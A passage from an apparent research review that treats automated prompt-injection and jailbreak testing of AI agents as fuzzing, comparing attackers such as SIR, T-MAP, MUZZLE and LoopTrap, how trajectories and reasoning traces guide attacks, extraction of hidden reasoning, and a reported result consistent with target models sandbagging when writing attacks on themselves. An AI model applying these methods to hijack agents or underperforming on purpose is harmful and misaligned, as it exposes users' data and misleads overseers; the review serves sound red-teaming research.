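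The energy rule may matter more, because it moves runs from one goal to another. All the goals in a campaign share the same 100 runs, about 11 for each. Without feedback, every injection gets one variant, so if VeriGrey takes its seeds in order, the runs are spread fairly evenly. With the energy rule, a goal whose injections keep leading to new tools gets up to three variants at a time, which leaves fewer runs for goals whose injections the agent ignores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large effect on hard goals to the rule's preference for the long and complex sequences these goals require. Hard goals may also have benefited from getting a larger share of the runs.

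Diagnosis doesn't depend on how VeriGrey labels a call, because the mutating model can detect that two sequences differ only in a search phrase, even if the corpus comparison treats them as different behaviours. Diagnosis could easily account for most of the 11.1 points, but nobody has checked. A simple experiment would test this by hiding the calls from the mutating model while leaving selection on, then doing the reverse, and repeating both with labels that contain only the tools' names.

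### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker gives a cleaner test of diagnosis if it reads failed runs but does not use them to decide which inputs to keep. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such an attacker to test computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop with mouse, keyboard and terminal. The injection sits in a forum comment that the agent reads during its task. SIR writes the injection by combining a few general principles from a library, which starts with 11 principles on how to word and place an injection. After a failure, an analyser model reads the run, works out what stopped the attack and adds a new principle that all later attempts can use, including those on other cases.

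The analyser receives the screens, the agent's actions, the result of the check on the attacker's goal, and any reasoning the model returns, which may be a running commentary or a summary. It has no access to the system prompt, token probabilities or the hidden reasoning behind the summary. Xiong and colleagues call this black-box access, but in fuzzing it would be called grey-box.

Adding this feedback raised SIR's success rate on 50 cases from 34% to 54% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 10% to 24% on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those increases amount to ten, seven and ten more cases. Both versions had up to ten attempts per case. An attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, and a program checked both outcomes on the machine afterwards.

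Because the number of attempts was equal, this is good evidence that lessons from failures help, but weaker evidence that the attacker needs the trajectories. Xiong and colleagues did not test an analyser that invents new principles without reading the failed runs, or one that knows only that they failed. A longer list of ideas might help by itself, and another of their results makes this a serious possibility. They added one principle that SIR had learned from attacks on Opus 4.6 to the starting library for attacks on Gemini, with no further feedback. Success rose from 8% to 18%, half the gain from the full feedback loop.

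The lessons also carried over to a different user task. On 50 new cases built around that task, with one attempt each and no more learning, the finished library raised the success rate from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. An outsider could therefore learn from the records of an agent it controls and use those lessons against an agent whose records it can't see.

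*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of reflection less clearly, because its ablation also changes the number of attempts. LoopTrap writes injections to convince an agent that its task is unfinished, so that it keeps working and running up costs. An attack succeeds if the agent takes more than twice its usual number of steps. After a failed attempt, a reflection model receives the injection, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the ratio of steps taken to the usual number, then suggests what to change.

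Without reflection, LoopTrap's average success over eight models fell by 6.2 points from 86.3%. But that version made only one attempt in each of its 20 episodes, whereas the full system made up to three. The full system also improved by 7.3 points as it ran about three times as many episodes, from 79% within five episodes to 86.3% by the sixteenth. Some of that gain came from lessons carried between episodes, but the extra attempts per episode could plausibly account for most of the effect of reflection.

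*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, includes the kind of comparison that the company's post on the Atlas browser agent lacked. It tests two ways for an attacker to use the same number of queries to the target. In best-of-*N* sampling, the attacker made *N* independent attempts, and a task counted as broken if any of them worked. In the sequential method, the attacker read the result of each attempt before writing the next. The sequential method did better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries, although the paper shows this only in a graph, without giving the numbers.

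The attacker queries the target through a tool that can return the target's trajectory, the log-likelihoods of its tokens, and comments from judge models. The log-likelihoods show how close the target came to writing something else, which an ordinary grey-box attacker doesn't get to see. The experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback helped, because Wallace and colleagues compared sequential attempts with independent ones but didn't compare a detailed record with a bare one. The attacker was also an ordinary model working from a prompt, not GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained for red teaming. The tasks tested whether a message could override higher-priority instructions, so they provide little evidence about long chains of tool calls.

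Sequential attempts can be powerful even when the attacker sees only the target's replies. In one example, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values. If each reply answers one yes-or-no question, this takes at most 14 questions, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ is more than the 10,000 possible PINs. Independent guessing would take about 5,000 tries on average. As in the fuzzing example with "bad!", the attacker needs fewer tries because it keeps partial progress, but here it can see that progress in the target's replies.

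### Combining records from many runs

The systems covered so far mostly learn from one failed run at a time. *T-MAP* (2026) describes an attacker that pools its records across runs. The test is of direct misuse, in which the attacker writes the user's request. The target agent has one of five sets of tools, for running code, using Slack, using Gmail, browsing the web or handling files.

T-MAP keeps an archive with 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack. Each cell holds the best prompt so far and its trajectory. To write a new prompt, T-MAP picks a successful cell as the parent and a random cell to improve. In a step called *cross-diagnosis*, an analyst model reads both trajectories, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the tools' outputs, and notes why the parent worked and what limited the other prompt. A second model then writes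 the new prompt. A judge model rates the run as a refusal, an error, a partial success or a full success, and the new prompt replaces the cell's old prompt if it does better.

This selection method rewards progress towards harm, whereas VeriGrey rewards new behaviour. The archive's variety comes from the labels on the prompts, so two cells could hold prompts that lead the agent to make the same tool calls.

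T-MAP also builds a *tool-call graph*. For every pair of tools the agent has used in succession, the graph records how often the step worked or failed, and why. For the office assistant, it might record that emailing a file straight after reading it failed because of a size limit, while making a transfer after reading a file worked. T-MAP shows these transitions to the model that writes the next prompt, whereas AFL uses transitions of this kind to decide which inputs to keep.

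The ablation tested the graph and cross-diagnosis separately. The full system filled 58.4% of the archive with fully successful attacks. Without the graph, the share fell to 45.7%, mainly because errors rose from 11.0% to 20.1%, while refusals barely changed. Without cross-diagnosis, the share fell to 49.8%, and refusals rose from 11.9% to 15.6%. The graph seems to help mainly once the agent has agreed to act, which fits the pattern in VeriGrey's results on hard goals. Reading the trajectories does more to get the agent to agree, perhaps because they include the agent's reasons for refusing.

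Simpler attackers with the same budget of 300 prompts per set of tools give a useful comparison:

| Attacker | What it learns from | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | nothing | 10.0% |
| Refinement within a cell | the trajectory of that cell's own prompt | 15.6% |
| Ordinary evolution | successful prompts from other cells, without their trajectories | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | trajectories from two cells, and the graph | 57.8% |

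Reading its own failures helped the second attacker only a little. The third did twice as well without reading any trajectories, because it could start from something that had already worked. Diagnosis seems to help when its lessons can be reused on other cases. SIR also fits this pattern. It needed only 1.2 to 3.2 attempts on average in the cases where it succeeded, so much of its benefit probably came from lessons learned on other cases. In LoopTrap, removing the library of templates drawn from successful attacks reduced performance by 7.9 points, slightly more than removing reflection on failed attacks.

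T-MAP also gives some early evidence on whether feedback leads to different failures. On average, it found 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls that led to full success, compared with 12.8 for ordinary evolution. But it also succeeded more often, and more successes will usually contain more distinct sequences. In the ablation, removing the graph or the diagnosis lowered the number from 23.9 to about 21. That drop is hard to distinguish from noise, since the two averages reported for the full system, 21.8 and 23.9, differ by about as much.

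A test with several sets of tools at once is more suggestive. In that test, 46% of T-MAP's distinct sequences crossed from one set of tools to another, compared with 14% to 23% for the other attackers. A leak that starts in the office assistant's files and ends in a bank transfer would be one such crossing. The paper credits the tool-call graph, which seems reasonable, but it doesn't report results for this test without the graph. The percentages also include unsuccessful sequences.

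### Studying the target before attacking

A trajectory can be useful before the attacker writes anything, because it shows which material the agent reads. An injection in an email attachment has no effect if the office assistant only opens the body of the message.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) uses trajectories in this way to test web agents. A proxy between the agent and its language model records everything that passes between them: prompts, page contents, tool calls and the model's output. MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's task with no attack. It then uses this record to rank the places where an outsider could leave text, according to how likely the agent is to see them, what access they require and how much text they hold. It also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to learn the steps involved.

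MUZZLE then leaves a placeholder in the best place, runs the agent again and finds the first request to the model that contains it. To try out an injection, it replaces the placeholder in that request with the injection and checks the model's next step. This takes one model call instead of a whole run. MUZZLE runs a full test only on injections that pass this check.

Syros and colleagues tested how the choice of place affected one goal, adding an unauthorised collaborator to a code repository. They ran each version five times, without retrying after a failure. When the place was chosen from the trajectory, the agent carried out the goal in two runs and started on it in a third. When the place was chosen at random or was always the title of an issue, the agent never started on the goal.

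The alternatives were very weak, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. Random selection often picked something that MUZZLE couldn't write to, such as a button, and the title was too short for any of the injections. Anyone who knew the website would have tried the comment box. With the trajectory, the attacker didn't need that knowledge, which is valuable for automation, but the test doesn't show that an attacker using the trajectory chooses better places than a person would.

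After a failed test, MUZZLE reads the new trajectory to decide what to change. If the agent saw the injection and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the agent saw only part of it or none of it, MUZZLE moves it. Across 11 goals with five runs each, complete attacks rose from 9 on the first try to 18 after up to five rounds of revision. Runs in which the agent at least adopted the attacker's goal rose only from 40 to 43, so the later rounds mostly helped with attacks that had already partly succeeded. But no control group got the same number of extra tries without the diagnosis, so some of the nine additional successes may be due to the extra tries alone.

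LoopTrap uses a much smaller record at this stage. It asks the agent four trivial questions, each with and without an injected instruction, and counts the steps the agent takes. If an instruction that claims authority makes the agent take many more steps, LoopTrap favours attacks of that kind. These eight runs raised the success rate by 4.6 points on average, although on GLM-5, one of the eight models, the rate was higher without them (77.0% against 71.8%).

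### The feedback ablations compared

Several of these tests at least roughly isolate the effect of diagnosis, but none isolates the effect of selecting for new behaviour, the central idea of coverage-guided fuzzing. Only VeriGrey's ablation tests such selection, and it does so in combination with the energy rule and probably diagnosis. The table reports each effect as the success rate with the feedback, followed by the rate without it.

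| System | Signal | Use | Effect | Budget | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | tool names and arguments | selection, energy and apparently diagnosis | 70.7% to 59.6%; on hard goals, 43.3% to 21.6% | up to 100 runs per campaign in both versions | one campaign for each of 97 user tasks |
| SIR | screens, actions, outcome and any reasoning returned | diagnosis, shared across cases | 54% to 34%, 24% to 10% and 28% to 8% on three agents | up to 10 attempts per case in both versions | one pass over 50 cases |
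| T-MAP, tool-call graph | successes and failures of each step between tools, with reasons | diagnosis, pooled over all runs | 58.4% to 45.7% | 300 prompts per set of tools | none reported |
| T-MAP, cross-diagnosis | two full trajectories, with reasoning | diagnosis | 58.4% to 49.8% | 300 prompts per set of tools | none reported |
| LoopTrap, reflection | actions, reasoning and ratio of steps | diagnosis | 86.3% to 80.1% | unequal: up to 60 attempts against 20 | 10 |
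| LoopTrap, probing | step counts from eight short runs | choosing the kind of attack | 86.3% to 81.7% | 20 episodes in both versions | 10 |
| MUZZLE, choice of place | the model's inputs and outputs, and page elements | choosing where to put the injection | 2 of 5 runs to 0 of 5 | one full attempt per run | 5 |
| GPT-Red's query tool, with a prompted attacker | can include the trajectory, token log-likelihoods and judges' comments | diagnosis, against independent attempts | better with feedback, but no figures printed | equal numbers of queries | none reported |

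## Letting the attacker use the target's reasoning

Tool calls show what an agent did but often not why. In the office assistant case, only the written reasoning shows whether the assistant refused the hostile message or overlooked it, and the attacker should change the message differently in each case. An attacker that could use the reasoning should therefore waste fewer attempts. Researchers have tried two ways of using it, with measured gains in attack success ranging from about 2 to 17 points.

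### Reading the trace or asking for a diagnosis

In the simpler design, the attacker reads the raw trace. After the refusal, it would find the passage where the assistant identifies the outsider's instruction as an attack. If that passage mentioned the unfamiliar address, the attacker could change how the message presents its sender. OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser agent works this way, using traces that OpenAI doesn't disclose to outside users.

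In the other design, the target explains why an attack on it failed. The tester keeps the session open and asks where the attack failed, which instruction, constraint or observation stopped it, and what would have to change. The target answers with its whole context still in place, including its instructions, the tools' outputs and any reasoning the session has kept. A separate attacker receives only the answer and writes the next attack.

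A diagnosis is much shorter than a trajectory, so the attacker doesn't have to search a long log for the relevant line, but it also can't check the diagnosis against the log. The design also requires someone who can question the target after the run. A developer can do this, as can a user engaged in direct misuse, who is already talking to the agent, but an outsider who has planted an email in the office assistant's inbox can't.

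### DTAP-Bench and the three role assignments

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic But a Poor Proposer*, split the attacker's work into *criticism* (explaining why an attack failed) and *proposal* (writing the next attack). They varied whether the target or a separate session did each job.

Their tests use DTAP-Bench, which is built from simulations of more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which has 1,998 injection tasks, 1,878 direct-misuse tasks and 2,806 ordinary tasks. Scripts fill the simulated accounts with data before each run. Afterwards, a judge written for that task checks the state of the accounts, for example whether a payment went through.

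This kind of judge matters when the attacker relies on the target's words. Chen and colleagues found that two of the agent frameworks they tested often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. A judge that read only the final message could easily have recorded these cases as safe refusals.

Each attack task comes with an attack that had already worked on a surrogate agent, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, so the tasks are not a random sample of what might go wrong. The platform's own attacker, DTAP-Red, found these attacks in at most ten iterations. Kang and colleagues also target this model and framework, so high success rates there are unsurprising. The benchmark is better suited to comparing attackers than to estimating how often agents fail.

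Kang and colleagues used four of the benchmark's 14 domains: telecoms, office workflow, customer relationship management and code. The targets were Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Agent Development Kit, and GPT-5.1 in both OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw. In each comparison, the same model served as target, critic and attacker, so a more capable critic can't explain the differences. These roles ran in separate sessions unless the design required a shared one. The outside critic follows DTAP-Red, in which a separate model reads the attack and the target's trajectory after each failure.

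| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | Direct misuse | Injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside critic | Separate attacker | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate attacker | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

### What the target adds as a critic

Letting the target diagnose its own failures raised the overall success rate by 5.9 points. The gain was larger for injection than for direct misuse, perhaps because an injection can fail in more places. The agent may never open the poisoned document, or a tool may return an error halfway through. The largest gain in any domain, however, was for direct misuse in office workflows, where success rose from 44.4% to 66.7%. Kang and colleagues suggest that failures in long tasks are hard to summarise for an outside critic.

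The overall gain may be an underestimate. For direct misuse, the three targets improved by 1.0, 9.8 and 5.7 points, yet the combined figure rose by only 2.9, from 73.1% to 76.0%. No single weighting of the three targets produces both totals, so they must come from different mixes of runs. Gemini, the hardest target, probably made up a smaller share of the outside critic's runs. If each target counts equally, the gains are 5.5 points for direct misuse and 10.5 for injection. The four comparisons on GPT-5.1 avoid this problem and show gains of 4.6 to 10.6 points.

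These are success rates, so they could reflect more failures of the same kind rather than new kinds. The paper's category tables show gains in many categories of harm and losses in others, which isn't enough to tell which is true.

### Why the target writes weaker attacks

When the target also wrote the next attack, the overall success rate fell by 17 points, although the procedure for diagnosing failures was the same. Open refusals explain part of the drop. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and from almost zero to 84% for GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw.

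In OpenAI's SDK, however, GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of tasks, but success on direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The target was apparently writing attacks that didn't follow its own diagnosis. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with *sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms without openly refusing, but they don't claim to have measured a motive. A tester using this design could conclude that the target is robust when the attacker is actually underperforming.

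This weakness seems to depend heavily on the model. Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of the tasks:

| GPT-5.5 in | Threat | Outside critic, separate attacker | Target as critic, separate attacker | Target in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SDK | Direct misuse | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI's SDK | Injection | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | Direct misuse | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
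| OpenClaw | Injection | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

Combining self-diagnosis with a separate attacker again worked best in all four settings. But the paper overstates how closely the ordering matches the earlier one, because the target in both roles now beat the outside critic in three of the four. Having the target write the attacks lowered performance by 2.4 to 10.6 points on GPT-5.5, compared with 18.7 to 29.5 on GPT-5.1. The advantage of self-diagnosis has held up better than the claim that targets write poor attacks.

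### What removing the reasoning isolates

Unlike an outside critic, a target acting as critic has its original instructions, the full results from its tools, its reasoning, and a session in which it took the actions itself. To test the effect of the reasoning separately, Kang and colleagues removed it from the target's context before asking the target for the diagnosis. They kept the rest of the history and the separate attacker.

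| Target | Threat | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Injection | 31% | 17% | 14 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Direct misuse | 42% | 25% | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's SDK | Injection | 82% | 67% | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's SDK | Direct misuse | 71% | 65% | 6 |

This is good evidence that reasoning improves a target's diagnosis of its own failures, because all four differences are in the same direction and the comparison changes little besides the reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker that reads the trace, because the target used the reasoning and the attacker saw only the resulting diagnosis. Kang and colleagues did not test an outside critic that received the same reasoning. Such a critic might do just as well, or it might misread reasoning that makes sense only alongside the target's instructions.

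The ablation also doesn't show how the reasoning helps. The tester asks the target what would have to change, so the target suggests part of the next attack as well as explaining why the last one failed. Reasoning could improve that suggestion even if the explanation were wrong. Removing the reasoning also removes a good deal of text about the task, accurate or not. Replacing the reasoning with the trace of a different run would help separate these effects.

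The results don't fit easily with the main experiment either. With full context, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's SDK scored 82% on injection and 71% on direct misuse in the ablation, but 66.1% and 85.5% in the main results. The ablation must have used different tasks or settings, and Kang and colleagues don't explain which. The difference between the two sets of figures therefore doesn't show how much of self-diagnosis's advantage comes from reasoning.

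The paper leaves its attack budgets, task counts and numbers of repeats to the supplementary material. These would affect how much weight the smaller differences deserve. If each condition had 100 independent tasks, for instance, the standard error of the difference between 71% and 65% would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{100} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.066,$$

or 6.6 points, which is more than the difference itself. The 17-point difference on Opus 4.7 would be about two and a half standard errors.

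### When the attacker reads the trace itself

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the other design directly, but on chat models that produce reasoning rather than on agents. The attacker, a small model without the usual safety training, gets up to ten attempts to obtain a harmful answer. After a refusal without visible reasoning, it starts again with a new framing. After a refusal with visible reasoning, it revises the request to address the concerns in that reasoning. If the answer is too weak, it makes the request more explicit.

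Hiding the reasoning disables only the second of these responses. Liang and colleagues hid it for two targets, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three collections of harmful requests. The attack success rate fell in all six comparisons, but only by 1.9 to 6 percentage points. In total, the attacker lost about 12 successes out of 308 requests. The average number of queries per successful attack rose by 0.07 to 0.25.

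This is close to a null result, but the test left little room for a benefit. On the HarmBench collection, 31 of the 50 attacks on o4-mini succeeded at the first attempt, before the attacker had a trace to read. Another 14 succeeded with the help of visible reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, the total fell by only two, so the attacker apparently succeeded another way in most of those 14 cases. The effect could have been larger on a harder target.

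Attackers can also learn a lot from an agent's visible behaviour. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes an attacker that sees tool calls, tool results and replies but no private reasoning. Rules label each run as a full success, a partial success, a detected attack or an ignored one, with a short explanation. A language model then uses the labels and the history of attempts to revise the injection.

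On Qwen3.5-27B, this revision raised the attack success rate from 24.2% to 66.7% on 120 cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful action. Both versions started from a collection of known disguises. The labels don't account for all of the gain, because the version with revision averaged 2.45 iterations per case and the version without it had one. Still, any claim that access to the target's reasoning helps an attacker has to be tested against attackers like this one, since most testers already have the information it uses.

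The labels would be less useful for the office assistant. The rules look for words in the agent's reply that show it detected the attack, but in the refusal the user receives an ordinary summary with no warning, so the rules would probably label both the refusal and the oversight as "ignored". Reasoning is likely to help most with failures like these, where the visible record doesn't show the cause, but it would add almost nothing after the mail server's error.

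*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also withholds the target's reasoning and private instructions from the attacker. The attacker sees the target's public actions, the surrounding tool output and its own earlier attempts, and it can insert several injections into a single run. Against Qwen3.5-9B with no extra training, an adaptive attacker of this kind succeeded in 41.3% of 1,187 cases. Neither *CoER* nor *IterInject* gave the attacker the target's reasoning to measure how much it would help.

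### What providers let outsiders see

A tester who runs an open-weight model can record its full reasoning trace, but the provider of a commercial model decides how much of the trace testers see. According to *EchoCoT* (2026), providers usually hide the raw trace but generally report how many tokens it contained, and they may offer a summary. When Xiong and colleagues tested SIR on commercial computer-use agents, SIR therefore learned from an edited version of the reasoning at best.

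Attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning. *EchoCoT* gives the target a tool for storing its reasoning, then uses the tool's replies to ask for a more complete copy. The attacker estimates how good each copy is from the reasoning summary and token count. It can't compare the copy with the original, so it may be working from a plausible reconstruction.

Self-diagnosis is another way around the restriction. If the session keeps the hidden reasoning, the target can use it and return a conclusion without showing the developer the trace. Kang and colleagues' ablation covers only the reasoning that the models and frameworks exposed, so it doesn't show how much hidden reasoning would add.

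A developer with access to the agent's raw traces may find attacks that outsiders would need far more attempts to discover. Finding them helps the developer fix the agent, but the campaign's success rate would overstate the risk from an outsider with the same number of attempts.

### How far traces reflect what drives behaviour

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as *faithful* to the extent that its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies, such as a model changing its style of argument to give the same answer to two questions whose answers should be opposite. The study found that models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

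Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or rephrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If a serious mistake in the steps doesn't change the answer, those steps probably had little effect on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and treats faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A tester therefore can't measure faithfulness once for a model and assume the result holds for every agent built on that model.

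*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*. A trace may contain no false steps and still omit the factor that decided the outcome, which can be as harmful to an attacker as a false explanation. Suppose the office assistant ignored a message because it came from an outside address, but its trace discussed only the confidentiality of salaries. Even if everything in the trace were true, the attacker would not know to change the sender.

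Much of this research concerns questions with short answers. There is less evidence from agents under attack, but it shows similar gaps. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests a defence that monitors an agent's activations for signs of an injection and, when it finds them, inserts a warning into the agent's reasoning. Of 4,260 defended runs, 108 were unsafe despite the warning. In a recurring type of failure, the agent correctly separated the user's task from untrusted content in its reasoning, then disregarded the distinction in its next tool call. The defence had supplied the start of that reasoning, so the mismatch may be less common when agents reason unaided.

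*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes traces that are helpful to an attacker and others that are not. In one hijacked run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it needed to accept some terms and conditions to see the reviews it was collecting. The terms were fake, and the trace shows which pretext worked. In another run, an agent followed the injection without producing any reasoning, possibly because the injected text had asked for brief narration. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often either happens, but they suggest that an attack can alter the trace as well as the behaviour and so deprive the attacker of feedback.

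Training a model against its traces, for example by penalising suspicious thoughts, can also make them less informative.

### How an unfaithful trace misleads a search

In the office-assistant example, an attacker that believed the trace about confidential salaries would write a better excuse for needing them, but the attempt would still fail because of the outside address. If the next trace again discussed confidentiality, the attacker would write yet another excuse. Repeating the run many times tends to average out random variation in an agent's behaviour, but not a consistent error in its explanations, so repetition wouldn't expose the mistake.

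Tool-call records are safer feedback than reasoning traces because the software around the model writes them. They can omit the cause of a failure, but they don't include a false one. AFL's branch counts have the same advantage. A reasoning trace is unusual as fuzzing feedback because the program under test writes it.

Misleading traces could also make an attacker who relies on diagnosis even more likely to stick to one route. If the assistant's traces never mention bank transfers, an attacker guided by them may miss that way of leaking salaries.

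In principle, extra information can't make the best possible attacker worse, because that attacker can always ignore it. In *CoER*, Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that, with a fixed number of interactions, feedback can only add to the strategies available. Real attackers don't have this guarantee, because a language model given a plausible explanation of a failure is quite likely to act on it, even when a random change would have been more likely to succeed.

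### A trace only has to predict which change works

However, a trace can help an attacker decide what to try next even if it isn't a true account of the target's reasoning. Suppose there are five possible changes to a failed injection and only one would work. An attacker that chooses at random is right 20% of the time. If the trace points to the right change 40% of the time, following it doubles the attacker's chances, even though the trace is wrong more often than right. A false explanation can also lead to the right change. For instance, the trace might attribute the failure to a suspicious tone when one particular word caused it, and a general rewrite could remove that word.

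A trace's accuracy should be compared with that of the attacker's other information, rather than with random choice. If tool calls and replies already let the attacker choose correctly half the time, blindly following a trace that is right 40% of the time will make its choices worse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took a related position in a 2025 post that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites. According to the post's title, a chain of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

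Kang and colleagues judge criticism by whether it leads to successful attacks. But a campaign's success rate doesn't show which diagnoses were correct, because an attacker with ten attempts can succeed after nine wrong diagnoses.

A stricter method is to commit to an explanation before testing it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, do this with an attacker that works from messages, actions and tool results. Before it writes an attack, it records why the attack should work and what evidence would refute that explanation. After the run, another model session marks the explanation as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. If an explanation has $c$ confirmations in $n$ conclusive tests, the attacker keeps it only if

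$$c \geq 3 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c+1}{n+2} \geq 0.6,$$

and at least one confirmed test must have caused the harm. Three confirmations in four tests are enough, with a score of 0.67, but three in five are not, with a score of 0.57.

Mao and colleagues then froze the explanations and used them to write one attack for each new case, without feedback. Removing the requirement to record refuting evidence lowered success on these cases by an average of 13.4 points. In one setting, they also removed a component that regularly audits the explanations. Success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on the new cases fell by 17.8 points. Explanations that seem to work during a search may therefore be of little use for predicting what will work on new cases.

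A tester could adapt this method to measure what reasoning traces add:

1. Collect failed runs and fix a list of possible changes, such as a new pretext, a different sender, a more conspicuous position or another way out for the data.
2. Ask a critic to choose one change for each run, using only the tool calls and the reply. Ask a fresh copy of the same critic to choose with the trace as well. Ask the target to choose from within its own session. Record every choice before going further.
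3. Have one attacker write all the changes on the list, without telling it who chose what, and run each several times.
4. Compare the success rates of the chosen changes.

If $p_i(d)$ is the success rate of change $d$ on failed run $i$, and the critic chooses $d_i^{+}$ with the trace and $d_i^{-}$ without it, the average value of the trace over $m$ failed runs is

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[p_i(d_i^{+}) - p_i(d_i^{-})\right].$$

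A positive $V$ would mean that the trace helps, whether or not it is faithful, and a negative $V$ would mean that it misleads. Comparing the critic that reads the trace with the target's own choice would add the condition missing from Kang and colleagues' experiment. With 50 failed runs, four changes and five repeats of each change, the test takes 1,000 runs, as many as ten full VeriGrey campaigns. Because the test covers every change on the list, it would also reveal any that work well but that the traces never suggest.

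## Deciding which attempts to build on

An attacker can learn from every failed run and still waste a campaign by varying the wrong inputs. Suppose a campaign against the office assistant is limited to 100 runs and has used 49. Its corpus holds three seeds from the earlier examples: one led to the refusal, one to the near miss with the salary file, and one to the rejected bank transfer with a salary in its reference line. The attacker must divide the remaining 51 runs among these seeds.

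The near miss looks promising because the assistant has tried to email the file several times. But the attacker has hardly explored the bank transfer, which might be easier to complete. *Seed scheduling* means choosing which seed to vary next and how many variants to make from it (its energy). Fuzzing researchers have proposed many schedules, and the main ones differ in the signals they use to prioritize seeds.

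### More energy for rare paths

The original AFL worked through its seeds in turn. Böhme and colleagues observed that most of the inputs a fuzzer generates follow the same few paths through the program, and they designed AFLFast to shift effort towards rarer ones. In their model, mutating a seed on path $i$ has some probability $p_{ij}$ of producing an input on path $j$. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the fuzzer needs about 1,000 mutations on average, and any energy far above that is wasteful. Nobody knows the probability in advance, so AFLFast starts with little energy and raises it each time it returns to a seed. Its best-known schedule, FAST, sets the energy of seed $i$ to

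$$E_i = \min\left(\frac{a_i}{b} \cdot \frac{2^{s_i}}{f_i},\ M\right).$$

Here $a_i$ is the energy AFL would have given the seed, $b$ is a constant greater than 1, $s_i$ is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen the seed, $f_i$ is the number of inputs that have followed the same path, and $M$ is a cap.

For the office assistant, let a path be the list of tools called, in order. With $a_i/b = 4$ for every seed and a cap of 10, the energies are:

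| Seed | Runs on this path ($f_i$) | Times chosen ($s_i$) | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 3 | 4 × 8 / 40 | 0.8 |
| Near miss | 8 | 3 | 4 × 8 / 8 | 4 |
| Rejected transfer | 1 | 1 | 4 × 2 / 1 | 8 |

After rounding, the refusal gets one more variant, the near miss gets four and the transfer gets eight. If all eight variants of the transfer end in refusals, its path count stays at 1 while the number of times it has been chosen rises to 2. The formula then gives 16, which is above the maximum, so the transfer gets 10 variants on the next visit.

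Böhme and colleagues report that, in 24 hours, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed.

### More energy for varied results

Entropic, a schedule for libFuzzer, is based on how much the fuzzer learns from a seed's variants. Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, measure this with Shannon's entropy, which is high when the next result is hard to predict. If a share $p_{ij}$ of the variants of seed $i$ show behaviour $j$, the seed's entropy is

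$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij},$$

and the fuzzer gives it energy in proportion.

Suppose ten variants of one injection lead to nine refusals and one attempt to email a file. The entropy of these outcomes is 0.47 bits. If ten variants of another injection lead to five refusals, three attempts to email a file and two bank transfers, the entropy is 1.49 bits, so the second seed gets about three times as much energy.

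In practice, the plain formula gave different seeds almost the same entropy because a few very common behaviours dominated the result (Wu, 2022, *Paper Reading*). Entropic therefore uses a threshold for how common a behaviour may be and bases the energy on rare behaviours. An agent tester would need a similar threshold if nearly every injection led to a refusal.

Böhme, Manès and Cha tested Entropic on more than 250 open-source programs, and it later ran on more than 25,000 machines. They reported in their summary of the code for libFuzzer that Entropic reached the same coverage in less than half the time on most of the programs in a standard test suite.

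### More energy near unexplored code

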